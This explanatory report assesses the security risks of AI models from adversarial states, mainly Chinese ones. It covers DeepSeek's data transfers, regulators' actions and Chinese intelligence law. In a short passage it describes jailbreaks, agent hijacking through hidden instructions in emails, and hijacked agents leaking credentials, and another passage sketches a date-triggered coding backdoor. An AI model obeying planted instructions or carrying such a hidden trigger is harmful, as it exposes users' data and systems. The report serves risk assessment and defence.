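# Security risks of AI models built under authoritarian governments: data exposure, political bias and possible backdoors

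## What these models are and why their origin matters

An adversarial-origin AI model is one developed in a state that the user's government treats as an adversary. Governments and companies considering such a model have four main worries: that users' data will reach a foreign intelligence service, that the model's answers will follow a ruling party's line, that its safeguards will be easy to break, and that its developer has planted a hidden behaviour that no test can rule out.

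Which countries count as adversaries depends on who is speaking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. When it published its results on the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented them as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". An official in Beijing could apply the same label to American models, and a bank in Brazil might consider both countries' models foreign but not hostile. But most of the evidence concerns China, because among the states that Western governments distrust, it is the only one whose models many people abroad use.

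### Weights, prompts and agents

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Training sets the weights. The developer's computers process enormous amounts of text, measure how badly the model predicts each next fragment, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. Further training on chosen examples and graded answers produces a model that follows instructions and refuses certain requests. These behaviours are encoded in the weights rather than written down as rules that an outsider could read. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) puts the number of weights in that model at 3 trillion.

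The prompt is the text given to the model, including the user's question and anything attached to it, such as a contract to summarise or a patient's notes. The model breaks this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces its reply one token at a time. Whoever operates the computer running the model can read both the prompt and the reply.

An agent is a model that an ordinary program has connected to tools. The model writes a step, such as a command to open a web page or run a script. The program carries out that step, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again to get the next step. This repeats until the task is done.

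Most of these Chinese models are open-weight. Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) uses the term for models whose trained weights anyone can download and run, unlike Claude or GPT models that customers can reach only through the company's servers. "Open source" is a stricter standard that also requires the training data and code. None of the sixteen notable open releases reviewed in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the data recipe that the standard definition requires. Someone who downloads such a model therefore gets the weights but has no way to check what went into them.

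### The developers and their reach

Five Chinese companies come up most often. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, publishes the Qwen family, which comes in many sizes. DeepSeek specialises in large models and became widely known abroad with R1 in January 2025. Moonshot makes Kimi. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, makes the GLM series and is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, a register of organisations subject to export restrictions. MiniMax publishes models under its own name. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists seven leading developers, these five plus Baidu and Tencent. Price helps explain the spread of Chinese models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for a US congressional commission, found that most Chinese labs publish their weights and charge far less than global competitors for high-end products.

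*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) provides the fullest public count of adoption, tracking about 1,500 prominent open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, including 942 million for Qwen, while American models had 723 million. A year earlier, American models had led by 177 million to 97 million. In February 2026, 70% of new derivative models (those made by further training or adapting another model) were based on Chinese models, up from 10% in November 2023.

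Later figures are larger and less consistent. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, cites Hugging Face's count of about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on its site in 2026, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. The better-known figure of 3 billion includes other platforms, such as China's ModelScope. Fortune (2026) describes the 3 billion as six months' downloads, while CCPIT calls it a cumulative total. Alibaba told Fortune that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, but Hugging Face's summer count, which Constellation Research quotes, was 151,448.

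Download counts are a poor measure of use. Lambert and Brand point out that every request for a model file counts, so automated software tests that repeatedly fetch the same small model inflate the total, while a company that copies a model once and serves millions of customers may add only one download. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of the downloads they tracked. Results are more mixed among large models, where OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super were downloaded far more than is typical for their size, and DeepSeek V3.2 far less. The regional figures also group models by the location of the developer's headquarters, so they do not show how many downloaders were outside China.

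Traffic data measures actual use more closely. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests on to many models, the Chinese share of open-model tokens rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months, according to Lambert and Brand. Mozilla found that by August 2026, seven of the ten busiest models there were Chinese open-weight models, even with closed models counted in the ranking. The rankings leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they show what developers choose when they compare models from many companies, and probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market.

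Estimates of how good the models are depend on who tests them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so an organisation that wants the strongest model it can download will currently end up with a Chinese one. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged by four months on average since January 2026.

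CAISI (2026) estimated a longer lag for an earlier model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, placing it about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own reported benchmarks suggested about two. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight as a measure of general ability because CAISI fixed its tests in advance and included some that are not public, which a developer cannot easily train for. The lag is also longer in cyberattack skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models but was still half a year behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached 28.5.

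### Four ways to use a model

People can reach the same model by four routes, and the route decides who reads the prompts.

When people use the developer's own app or website, the developer receives everything they type, normally along with account and device details. If the company or its servers are in China, the Chinese authorities can pressure the company to hand over that data.

The developer's API lets other software send prompts to the developer's machines, so the developer again receives the text. The person who wrote it may not know this. A shop's customer-service chatbot, for example, can forward each message to a model company abroad without any notice on the screen. The shop also sees the conversation.

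Once the weights are public, a third company can load them on its own machines and sell access. Customers' prompts then go to that host rather than to the model's developer. Lambert notes that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires hosting businesses above a $20 million threshold to sign a separate agreement. Such an agreement does not in itself give Moonshot any customer's text. Customers need to know which host is answering and which country's law it operates under. This can take some checking, because a marketplace may offer the developer's own API as one of several suppliers of the same model.

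Self-hosting means running the downloaded weights on machines that the user controls, whether owned or rented, so no model company sees the user's data. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro this way on cloud-based chips. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that two congressional committees otherwise alarmed by Chinese AI accepted that such hosting substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. The largest models are hard to self-host because of their size. Small models run on a laptop, but a model with 3 trillion parameters, even compressed to half a byte each, takes up 1.5 terabytes, which is more than the combined memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. Many organisations that want the largest models will therefore rent them from a host.

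The weights file of a self-hosted Chinese model cannot send data back to its developer, though many people fear this. The file is a table of numbers that a separate program reads and uses to compute text. That program can open a network connection, and so can any extra code bundled with the model, which is a reason to get the software from a trusted source and to use file formats that hold only numbers.

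A self-hosted model can still send data out if it runs as an agent, with a surrounding program that executes what it writes. If the machine has network access and the model writes a command to upload a folder to an outside address, the program uploads the folder. The model could write such a command because an attacker has manipulated it or because its training planted the behaviour. An organisation that self-hosts a model to keep its data in-house therefore brings back some of the risk of exposure when it connects the model to email and the web.

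### The four risks

Data exposure is the risk that prompts, files or account details reach the developer and, through it, its government. The government might obtain them by compelled disclosure, in which law or official pressure forces a company to hand over data.

Party-line answers follow the ruling party's position or avoid subjects it forbids. A model might decline to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, or give only the Chinese government's account of Taiwan's status. Such answers do the most harm where readers do not expect them, such as in a summary or a school exercise.

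Weak safeguards leave a model open to jailbreaks and agent hijacking. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. For example, a user might request working malware under the pretext of writing a scene in a novel. Jailbreaks usually harm third parties, while agent hijacking targets the user. An attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent acts on them. An email might contain an instruction in white text to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent out users' login credentials.

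A backdoor is a behaviour that is deliberately built into a model and stays dormant until a particular input, called the trigger, appears. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a date or a context. For example, a coding model might write sound software unless the prompt shows a date after 1 January 2028, in which case it leaves a gap in every login check. A tester who does not know the trigger can try thousands of prompts and see only good behaviour.

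| Way of use | Who sees the prompts | Data exposure | Party-line answers | Weak safeguards | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app | The developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's API | The developer and the company whose product calls it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Third-party host | The host | Not to the developer, unless an agent sends data out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-hosting | The user's own organisation | Not to the developer, unless an agent sends data out | Yes, though fine-tuning can reduce it | Yes, though the operator can add filters | Yes |

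Running a model on a trusted server removes most of the first risk but leaves the other three largely in place, because they come from the model's training, which determined its weights. A downloaded file also does not change, so researchers can examine it for as long as they like. A developer that runs its own service can change the model at any time or serve a different one to selected customers, so it hardly needs a backdoor.

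The country of origin also matters more for some risks than for others. CNAS argues that the most significant dangers of Chinese AI come from the political system that builds and shapes it, but grants that some come with any capable system that lacks adequate safeguards. The argument is strong for data exposure and party-line answers, since both depend on what a government can demand of a company. It is weaker for poor safeguards, because a developer anywhere can neglect safety training, and a jailbreak works the same way whatever the developer's nationality. Origin affects the motive and opportunity to plant a backdoor, but a user can't infer much from it about whether a given model file contains one.

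Users may not know where a model came from. The House Homeland Security Committee warned in 2026 that a model can be downloaded, adapted and renamed, then built into other products that do not disclose its origin. The permissive licences on DeepSeek's and many of Qwen's models allow this. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data) changes some of the model's behaviour but keeps much of the rest, so a product with an American name, running on an American server, may still behave in ways the original developer trained into it.

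## Where the DeepSeek app sent its users' data

The best-documented case of data exposure involves DeepSeek's own chatbot, which became the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States in late January 2025. Over the next three months, security companies examined its servers, iPhone app and login page, and South Korea's privacy regulator obtained documents from the company about its transfers abroad. They found careless security and a good deal of data going to Chinese companies. Whether Chinese intelligence ever read any of that data is much harder to establish. The findings all apply to the app and website that DeepSeek runs, not to self-hosted copies of its models.

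### What DeepSeek told its users

Since at least July 2024, DeepSeek had stated in its privacy policy that it stored personal information on servers in China and kept users' input for as long as they had an account. Jitterbit's *Why experts are urging caution over new Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek* lists the main items collected: email address, phone number, date of birth, chat histories, and anything the user typed or spoke. The policy also covered IP addresses, phone models, language settings and "keystroke patterns or rhythms", a phrase that Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data* highlighted.

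The keystroke clause caused alarm because people type with distinctive timing, which can help identify them even when they use a false name. DeepSeek later told the South Korean regulator that it had never collected such data in any country. It said it had written the clause before deciding what the service would record, and it then deleted the clause. None of the outside tests contradicted the company's account.

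Most of DeepSeek's other data practices are similar to those of American chatbots. OpenAI, Google and Meta also store prompts and record device details, though their policies did not mention keystrokes. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025), Nam Seok, the official who led the Korean investigation, noted that ChatGPT also sends data abroad, but objected that DeepSeek had neither told its users nor asked their permission. Like its competitors, DeepSeek trained its models on users' prompts, but users could not opt out until 17 March 2025. The larger difference is which government can make demands on the company holding the data, and comparing privacy policies cannot settle how much that matters.

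### An open database and a careless app

Researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, found about 30 public DeepSeek web addresses, most of them harmless, such as the chatbot page and the technical documentation. They then looked for open ports (numbered channels through which a server accepts connections) beyond the two that websites normally use. Within minutes they had reached an internal log database that required no password and accepted commands typed into an ordinary browser.

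One table held more than a million log entries going back to 6 January 2025. They included users' chats in plain text, secret access keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Wiz warned that an attacker might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the server, depending on how DeepSeek had configured the database. Wiz listed the tables but ran no intrusive queries, so it did not confirm this. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported the exposure, but Wiz had found it within minutes, so others could well have found it earlier.

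NowSecure (2025), a company that tests mobile apps, ran the iPhone version on real devices and inspected its traffic. Apple's built-in protection stops apps from sending data unencrypted, but DeepSeek had switched it off for the whole app, which sent some registration and device details in readable form. Anyone able to watch the connection, such as the operator of a hotel's wifi, could read these details, and an attacker with more control of the network could change them.

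In other places the app did use encryption, but badly. NowSecure found that it used an outdated method, Triple DES, with the key written into the app, so anyone who takes a copy of the app apart can recover the key. The researchers found that this encryption was protecting a user ID that the app had generated. They also recovered login details from a cache on the phone, though an attacker would normally need the unlocked phone in hand to do the same.

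The unencrypted traffic NowSecure described from the iPhone app contained device information, while the chats went over an encrypted connection. This makes the iPhone findings less serious than those of Wiz, which found the chats themselves exposed.

NowSecure and Wiz both sell protection against the kind of problem they announced, which gave them a reason to publicize it. But their technical claims are specific enough for others to check, and neither company presented the flaws as peculiar to China. NowSecure called DeepSeek "high profile, but not unique", and Wiz blamed the speed at which young AI companies grow. An unsecured database is also weak evidence of state spying, because a government that can order a company to hand over its chats has little need for one. Criminals and other countries' intelligence services, however, would find it very useful.

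### Prompts sent to a ByteDance company

NowSecure also found that some of the app's traffic went to Volcano Engine (also written Volcengine), the cloud-computing business of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. One of the destination addresses appeared to be in the United States and belonged to an American telecoms company's network. NowSecure argued that a server's location reveals little about who controls it or where the data goes next. Its researchers could not trace the data further from outside.

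South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission was able to demand answers from DeepSeek. It sent the company a formal inquiry on 31 January 2025, two weeks after the service launched in the country, and published its preliminary findings on 24 April. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports the commission's finding that DeepSeek had sent personal data to three companies in China and one in the United States without users' consent and without mentioning the transfers in its policy. Volcano Engine had received the text of users' prompts, along with device, network and app information.

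DeepSeek acknowledged the transfers to Volcano Engine. It said it used the company's cloud services to fix security weaknesses and improve the user experience, and that Volcano Engine was legally separate from ByteDance. The commission answered that these purposes did not require sending whole prompts, and DeepSeek blocked the transfers from 10 April. The legal separation between Volcano Engine and ByteDance offers little reassurance to a user worried about the Chinese state, since both companies are Chinese. But businesses commonly process customers' text on rented servers, and the commission objected to the lack of consent and disclosure and to the amount of data sent.

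The widely repeated figure of 1.5 million affected South Koreans is probably much higher than the number of people who used the app in the month it covers. The commission estimated about 50,000 daily users over that month, and multiplying that by 30 days gives 1.5 million. This counts someone who used the chatbot on ten days ten times. But the month ended when DeepSeek withdrew the app from South Korean stores, and people who already had it could keep using it. DeepSeek did not block the transfers until nearly two months later.

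### South Korea's terms

DeepSeek took the app down on 15 February at the commission's request and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. To satisfy the commission it had to delete the prompts it had already sent to Volcano Engine, establish a legal basis for transfers abroad and publish a full privacy policy in Korean. The commission also advised it to erase any data from children under 14, improve its security and appoint a proper local representative. These were recommendations, but under Korean law a company that accepts them within ten days is treated as if it had received a binding order and must report its progress within 60 days.

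The app returned on 28 April. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that the new policy disclosed transfers to four companies, three in China and one in the United States, and told users that they could refuse. A commission official said at the time that the deletion of the old prompts had "not yet been verified". The settlement required DeepSeek to disclose the transfers and give them a legal basis, but it did not keep Korean data out of China. Privacy law is mostly designed to impose such requirements, which fall well short of what someone worried about espionage would want.

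Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*, an entry in a tracker of technology regulation, marks the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. The commission has continued to monitor the company. NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신…개보위, 뤼튼·오픈AI 등 개선권고* (2026) reports that on 9 September 2026 the commission told five businesses, including DeepSeek, to improve how they handle privacy enquiries. DeepSeek had answered Korean users in Chinese. OpenAI had directed callers to an email address but did not reply to messages sent there, and the Korean AI company Wrtn had not answered at all.

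### Italy's block and Berlin's notice

European regulators relied mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. On 28 January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it (Christakis and Raj, 2026, *DeepSeek One Year Later*).

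Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, found that the website still worked in Italy, as did the app for people who had already registered. The Garante announced in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that on 30 January 2025 it had barred the two DeepSeek companies from processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect, and opened an investigation. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, describes the order as definitive and notes that the Garante considered the storage of data in China a breach of the GDPR's security rules. The ban was still in force at the end of January 2026. Italy had also banned ChatGPT in March 2023, but lifted that ban within weeks, after OpenAI cooperated.

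On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from Germany, stop sending data to China or meet the legal conditions for those transfers. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, as she explained in *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany* (2025). She did so under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that lets anyone report unlawful material to a platform and requires the platform to review the report. She argued that DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data was as well protected in China as in the EU.

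Apple and Google were free to disagree, and they left the app up. It was still available in their German stores in January 2026.

Christakis and Raj doubt that Kamp relied on the right part of the GDPR. Its chapter on transfers governs a company that passes personal data to another company outside the EU. When someone in Munich types a question directly into a service run from Hangzhou, they argue, there is no exporter, and official EU guidance places almost exactly this situation outside the chapter. DeepSeek would still have to protect the data properly, inform the user clearly and have a lawful basis for using the data, and the Italian order relied on duties of that kind. The objection may not defeat the whole notice, because Kamp also referred to Chinese processors to which DeepSeek passes the data. That looks more like the transfers between companies that the chapter was written for.

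Other European authorities asked questions or warned the public, often with little visible result. Ireland's regulator requested information on 29 January 2025 and had published nothing further a year later. After an interim ruling in Greece in May 2025, DeepSeek appointed a representative in Vienna whom EU users and regulators can contact. The company also rewrote its policy for Europeans. The version of 22 December 2025 states that DeepSeek stores data in China and uses personal data to train its models. Christakis and Raj could not find a clear way in the policy for Europeans to opt out of that training.

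They attribute the better result in South Korea partly to the commission's reputation for tough enforcement and partly to how much DeepSeek wanted each market. Western regulators had limited leverage over a company with so many users elsewhere. They cite Microsoft research that put DeepSeek's market share at 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia, but low in the West.

### Access by Chinese intelligence

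Feroot Security, a Canadian web security company, made the most suggestive technical finding. It decoded a heavily obfuscated script on DeepSeek's web login page and found links to the identity-checking systems of China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. US regulators refused China Mobile permission to operate in the country in 2019, and the Pentagon has linked it to the Chinese military. *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company* (Tau, 2025) reports that two academics, Joel Reardon at Calgary and Serge Egelman at Berkeley, checked the code at the Associated Press's request and both confirmed the links.

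Neither Feroot nor the academics saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins from North America. Reardon thought the code probably ran for some users or some login methods. DeepSeek may have an innocent reason for the code, such as using China Mobile to verify customers with Chinese mobile numbers. That would fit the test results, but it is a guess. The analysis covered only the website, so it does not show what the phone app did.

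Two months later, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made a much stronger claim. According to Radio Free Asia's summary of its 16 April 2025 report, the committee said that DeepSeek sends American users' information directly to the Party through infrastructure connected to China Mobile. It called the data of millions of Americans a "high-value open-source intelligence asset", although open-source intelligence normally means publicly available material. The committee also alleged that DeepSeek alters or suppresses up to 85% of its responses to suit the Party, presumably referring to political questions rather than everyday use.

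The public evidence supports only the first step of the committee's claim about data, which is that the login page contained code pointing to China Mobile. The claim also requires that this code sent American users' data to China Mobile, and that China Mobile passed the data to the Party. Testers looked for the code sending such data and did not see it. State ownership of China Mobile makes the last step plausible but doesn't show that it happened. The focus on China Mobile is also somewhat of a distraction, because DeepSeek already keeps the chats on servers in China, and an agency that wanted them could go to DeepSeek directly.

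In June 2025 an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance network. The official may have been relying on secret intelligence but made no evidence public, so outsiders can give the statement only as much weight as any other from an anonymous government source. Other official statements warned only of potential harm. For example, when the US Navy told its members on 24 January 2025 not to use DeepSeek, it cited "potential security and ethical concerns" but no known leak.

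MLex's *China denies data collection, storage requests amid South Korea's DeepSeek allegations* (2025) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson answered the Korean findings with a general denial, saying that China has never required companies or individuals to collect or store data unlawfully for the government, and never will. Because the denial covers only unlawful collection and storage, it does not rule out demands that Chinese law permits. DeepSeek did not answer the Associated Press's questions about China Mobile.

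No public investigation has found an order to DeepSeek from a Chinese security agency, a record of chats handed over, or a case in which the authorities acted on something a foreign user had typed. Wiz examined a database that DeepSeek had left open, NowSecure and Feroot examined software running on the user's side, and the Korean commission relied largely on what DeepSeek chose to submit. None of these methods would detect an employee giving a copy of someone's chats to an official in Hangzhou who asked for it. The case for worrying about intelligence access therefore rests mainly on where the data is stored and on Chinese laws that oblige companies to assist the security services.

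## What China's intelligence law can compel a developer to do

Foreign critics of Chinese technology cite the National Intelligence Law, which China's legislature passed in June 2017, more than any other law. Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law" and to keep any secrets of intelligence work they learn. The article does not mention data or software. A security agency seeking a company's records could use more specific provisions, some of them in other laws.

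### The wording of the laws

The official Chinese text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国家情报法* (2017), gives its powers to the intelligence arms of the state security organs, the police and the military. Article 14 lets these agencies seek "necessary support, assistance, and cooperation" from organisations and citizens. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* translates the verb, *yaoqiu*, as "request", while China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal* (2020) uses "require". The word can mean either, but because Article 7 already imposes a duty to cooperate, "require" seems the safer reading for a company to assume.

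The law's main limit is Article 8, which requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids officers from abusing their powers or leaking personal information. The law was last amended in 2018, according to the Japanese trade agency JETRO's translation, *中華人民共和国国家情報法* (updated March 2026).

Two other laws deal with data and networks more directly. DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), a translation from a Stanford project, contains the clearest power to obtain records. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, including anyone who provides a service over a network, to give security agencies technical help. China amended that law in October 2025, with effect from January 2026. This requirement is now Article 30 in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the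 People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre.

| Provision | What an agency may obtain | Approval the text requires | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Law, Article 14 | "Necessary support, assistance, and cooperation" | None specified, but the work must be lawful | Up to 15 days' detention for obstruction, or prosecution |
| Intelligence Law, Article 16 | Answers to questions; files, materials and objects | Approval under state rules, and identification | The same |
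| Data Security Law, Article 35 | Data needed for national security or a criminal investigation | "Strict approval procedures" | Fines for the company and its responsible managers |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 30 | "Technical support and assistance" | None specified, but the work must be lawful | No specific fine |

### A request for one user's chats

Suppose the state security bureau in Hangzhou wants the chat history of a journalist in Lisbon. She uses a chatbot made by a Hangzhou company, which stores her conversations on its own servers in that city.

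The bureau's most direct route is Article 35 of the Data Security Law. That law defines data as any record in electronic or other form, so it covers chats, and it does not distinguish between Chinese and foreign users. The bureau would have to be safeguarding national security or investigating a crime, and it would have to complete the "strict approval procedures", which the law leaves to other state rules. Neither Article 35 nor Articles 14 and 16 of the Intelligence Law mention a court, so the officials who approve the request would apparently work for the same state that is making it.

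The company could object if an officer arrived without approval or identification, because the law requires both. Under Article 27 of the Intelligence Law, it could also complain about an abuse of power, and the authority receiving the complaint would have to investigate. But none of these provisions lets the company take its objection to an independent judge before handing over the chats.

A company that refuses a valid request under Article 35 can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $74,000), and the managers responsible can be fined smaller amounts. A large technology company could easily afford this. Its staff have more to fear from the Intelligence Law's penalty for obstruction, which state security organs can impose themselves. The law does not define obstruction, so an employee who politely declined to help could not be sure of avoiding the penalty.

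The company probably could not tell the journalist. Article 35 does not forbid this, but Article 7 of the Intelligence Law requires anyone who learns secrets of intelligence work to keep them, and Article 29 allows up to 15 days' detention for leaking related state secrets. Article 8 of the 2023 counter-espionage law, in LexisNexis' *Counter-Espionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), imposes a similar duty. China has also added a category of "work secrets" for information that falls short of a state secret but could do harm if leaked, according to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025). Whether a particular request is a secret depends on how the authorities classify it, so a cautious company lawyer would advise saying nothing.

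If Portuguese police asked for the same chats, the company would need the Chinese government's permission to provide them. Article 36 of the Data Security Law requires organisations in China to get this permission before giving data stored there to foreign courts or police. If a violation has serious consequences, the company faces a fine of up to 5 million yuan, ten times the maximum for refusing China's own security services.

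### If the server is abroad

Moving the journalist's chats to a server in Frankfurt would limit how far some of these provisions apply. The Cybersecurity Law applies to networks within mainland China. The Data Security Law applies to data handling there, and to conduct abroad only if it harms China's security, its public interest or the rights of its citizens and organisations. Article 36 of that law covers only data stored on the mainland, so it would no longer restrict what the company gave to European police.

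The Intelligence Law has no such territorial limit. Article 10 allows agencies to work inside and outside China, and Article 7 applies to any organisation. The bureau could therefore approach the parent company in Hangzhou instead of the German subsidiary. If an engineer there can log in to the Frankfurt server, the bureau can ask the engineer to copy the chats. It could also argue that the Data Security Law applies after all, since the engineer would be handling the data from inside China.

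Lawyers have disagreed about whether the Intelligence Law applies to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In 2018, the telecoms company Huawei submitted an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which concluded that the law did not cover Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. In 2019, the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling found that the law could cover the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese groups, but it relied on a literal reading of an English translation and did not interpret the law as a Chinese court would.

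In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Cory (2026) said that the Data Security Law requires Chinese companies to report data generated overseas to the authorities on request. The law contains no such general rule. His point that a company would face conflicting laws is better supported, because the country where the server is located may prohibit the disclosure that Beijing wants. He quotes a December 2020 advisory from the US Department of Homeland Security, which warned that Chinese data-centre operators might have to share data secretly even where local law forbids it.

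A foreign server therefore protects users only if nobody in China can access it. Companies can arrange this with separate staff, separate passwords and encryption keys held abroad, but customers have to take much of that on trust.

### Two days to report a flaw

A separate set of rules gives the Chinese state early knowledge of software vulnerabilities. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the internet regulator and the police ministry issued them jointly on 12 July 2021, with effect from 1 September (Mok, 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). A company that learns of a flaw in its product must check it, judge how serious it is and repair it promptly. It must also report the flaw within two days on a platform run by the industry ministry, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun Law Offices. The deadline still applies,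 according to the legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* reports that companies must pass on to the ministry every vulnerability report they receive, including those from outside researchers. If a security tester in Canada privately warned a Chinese developer about a flaw in its chatbot app, the ministry could have the details before the developer had released a fix. Anyone who obtained the report before then could attack people still using the faulty version.

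Critics infer that intelligence agencies receive these reports. The police ministry helped issue the rules, which makes the inference more plausible because the Intelligence Law gives powers to police intelligence units. But the rules require reporting to the industry ministry, and the reports would then have to be shared within the government. The rules also exist to get flaws repaired, which is a normal aim for a regulator.

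It is unclear how far the vulnerability-reporting rules cover AI models. A programming error in a chatbot app is a conventional software flaw, but a model's susceptibility to a particular jailbreak comes from its training, and a developer could reasonably doubt that this counts as a "vulnerability". In any case, requiring developers to report flaws is different from requiring them to create flaws.

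### Could an agency order changes to a model?

None of the three laws mentions altering a product for intelligence purposes. An agency that wanted a developer to plant a backdoor before releasing a model would have to rely on general phrases such as "necessary support, assistance, and cooperation" or "technical support and assistance", which are broad enough for an official to cite. Article 12 of the Intelligence Law also lets agencies form cooperative relationships with organisations and commission work from them, so a willing developer could plant a backdoor without being compelled.

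Article 35 of the Data Security Law would be less useful for changing a model, because it concerns only obtaining data. It might let an agency take a copy of an unreleased model, since weights are electronic records. The agency could then study the model's weaknesses before anyone else outside the company had seen it.

Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids providers of network products and services to install malicious programs, and Article 50 applies the same ban to any software that people supply. Neither article exempts work done for a security agency. A developer ordered to install a backdoor could therefore argue that doing so would be illegal and that it owes help only "in accordance with law". The agency might reply that a model's weights are numbers, not a program, or that its own authorisation makes the work lawful. No independent court would settle the matter, so the ban offers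 foreign users little protection.

Planting a backdoor also takes more work than copying someone's chats, which an employee can do with a single database query. Altering a model requires suitable training examples, computing time and tests that the trigger works and nothing else has changed. If the developer publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them has a copy of the evidence. Chinese companies and government offices may use the same file, so a careless backdoor would endanger them too. For these reasons, requests to plant backdoors are likely to be rarer than requests for data, but they remain possible.

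The agency could also bypass the company's management, because Articles 7 and 14 apply to individual citizens as well as organisations. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that China's security laws may compel Chinese nationals working in China for American companies to help its intelligence services. By the same reasoning, an agency could approach one engineer who prepares a model's training data. The laws are worded broadly enough to allow this, but that is not evidence that any agency has done it.

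### The dispute over Article 7

Murray Scot Tanner, an American analyst, was among the first to read the Intelligence Law broadly. His *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) described its obligations as "ill-defined and open-ended" and argued that it moved citizens' duties from defence towards offence. Citizens had long been required to help catch spies, and now the state could apparently call on them to help with its own spying. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, makes the stronger claim that the law was meant to tell Chinese people they "had no choice but to become intelligence collectors".

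Gu Bin, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, argued in the Financial Times that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying and that intelligence work must be defensive. His reading is hard to accept because, under Article 2, intelligence work is also meant to inform major national decisions and support economic development, and Article 10 lets agencies use "necessary" methods abroad.

Jeremy Daum, a Yale researcher who edits the website China Law Translate, offered a more careful version of the narrow reading in 2024. He thought it far from clear that Article 7 was meant to make people actively gather or share information. The article has no penalty of its own, and the law punishes obstruction, which is not obviously the same as failing to volunteer. The phrase "in accordance with law" may also refer to other statutes, including China's personal information law. Daum looked to Article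 11 for the meaning of "intelligence", which the law does not define. That article requires agencies to collect information about acts endangering China's security that foreigners commit, direct or fund, or carry out with people in China.

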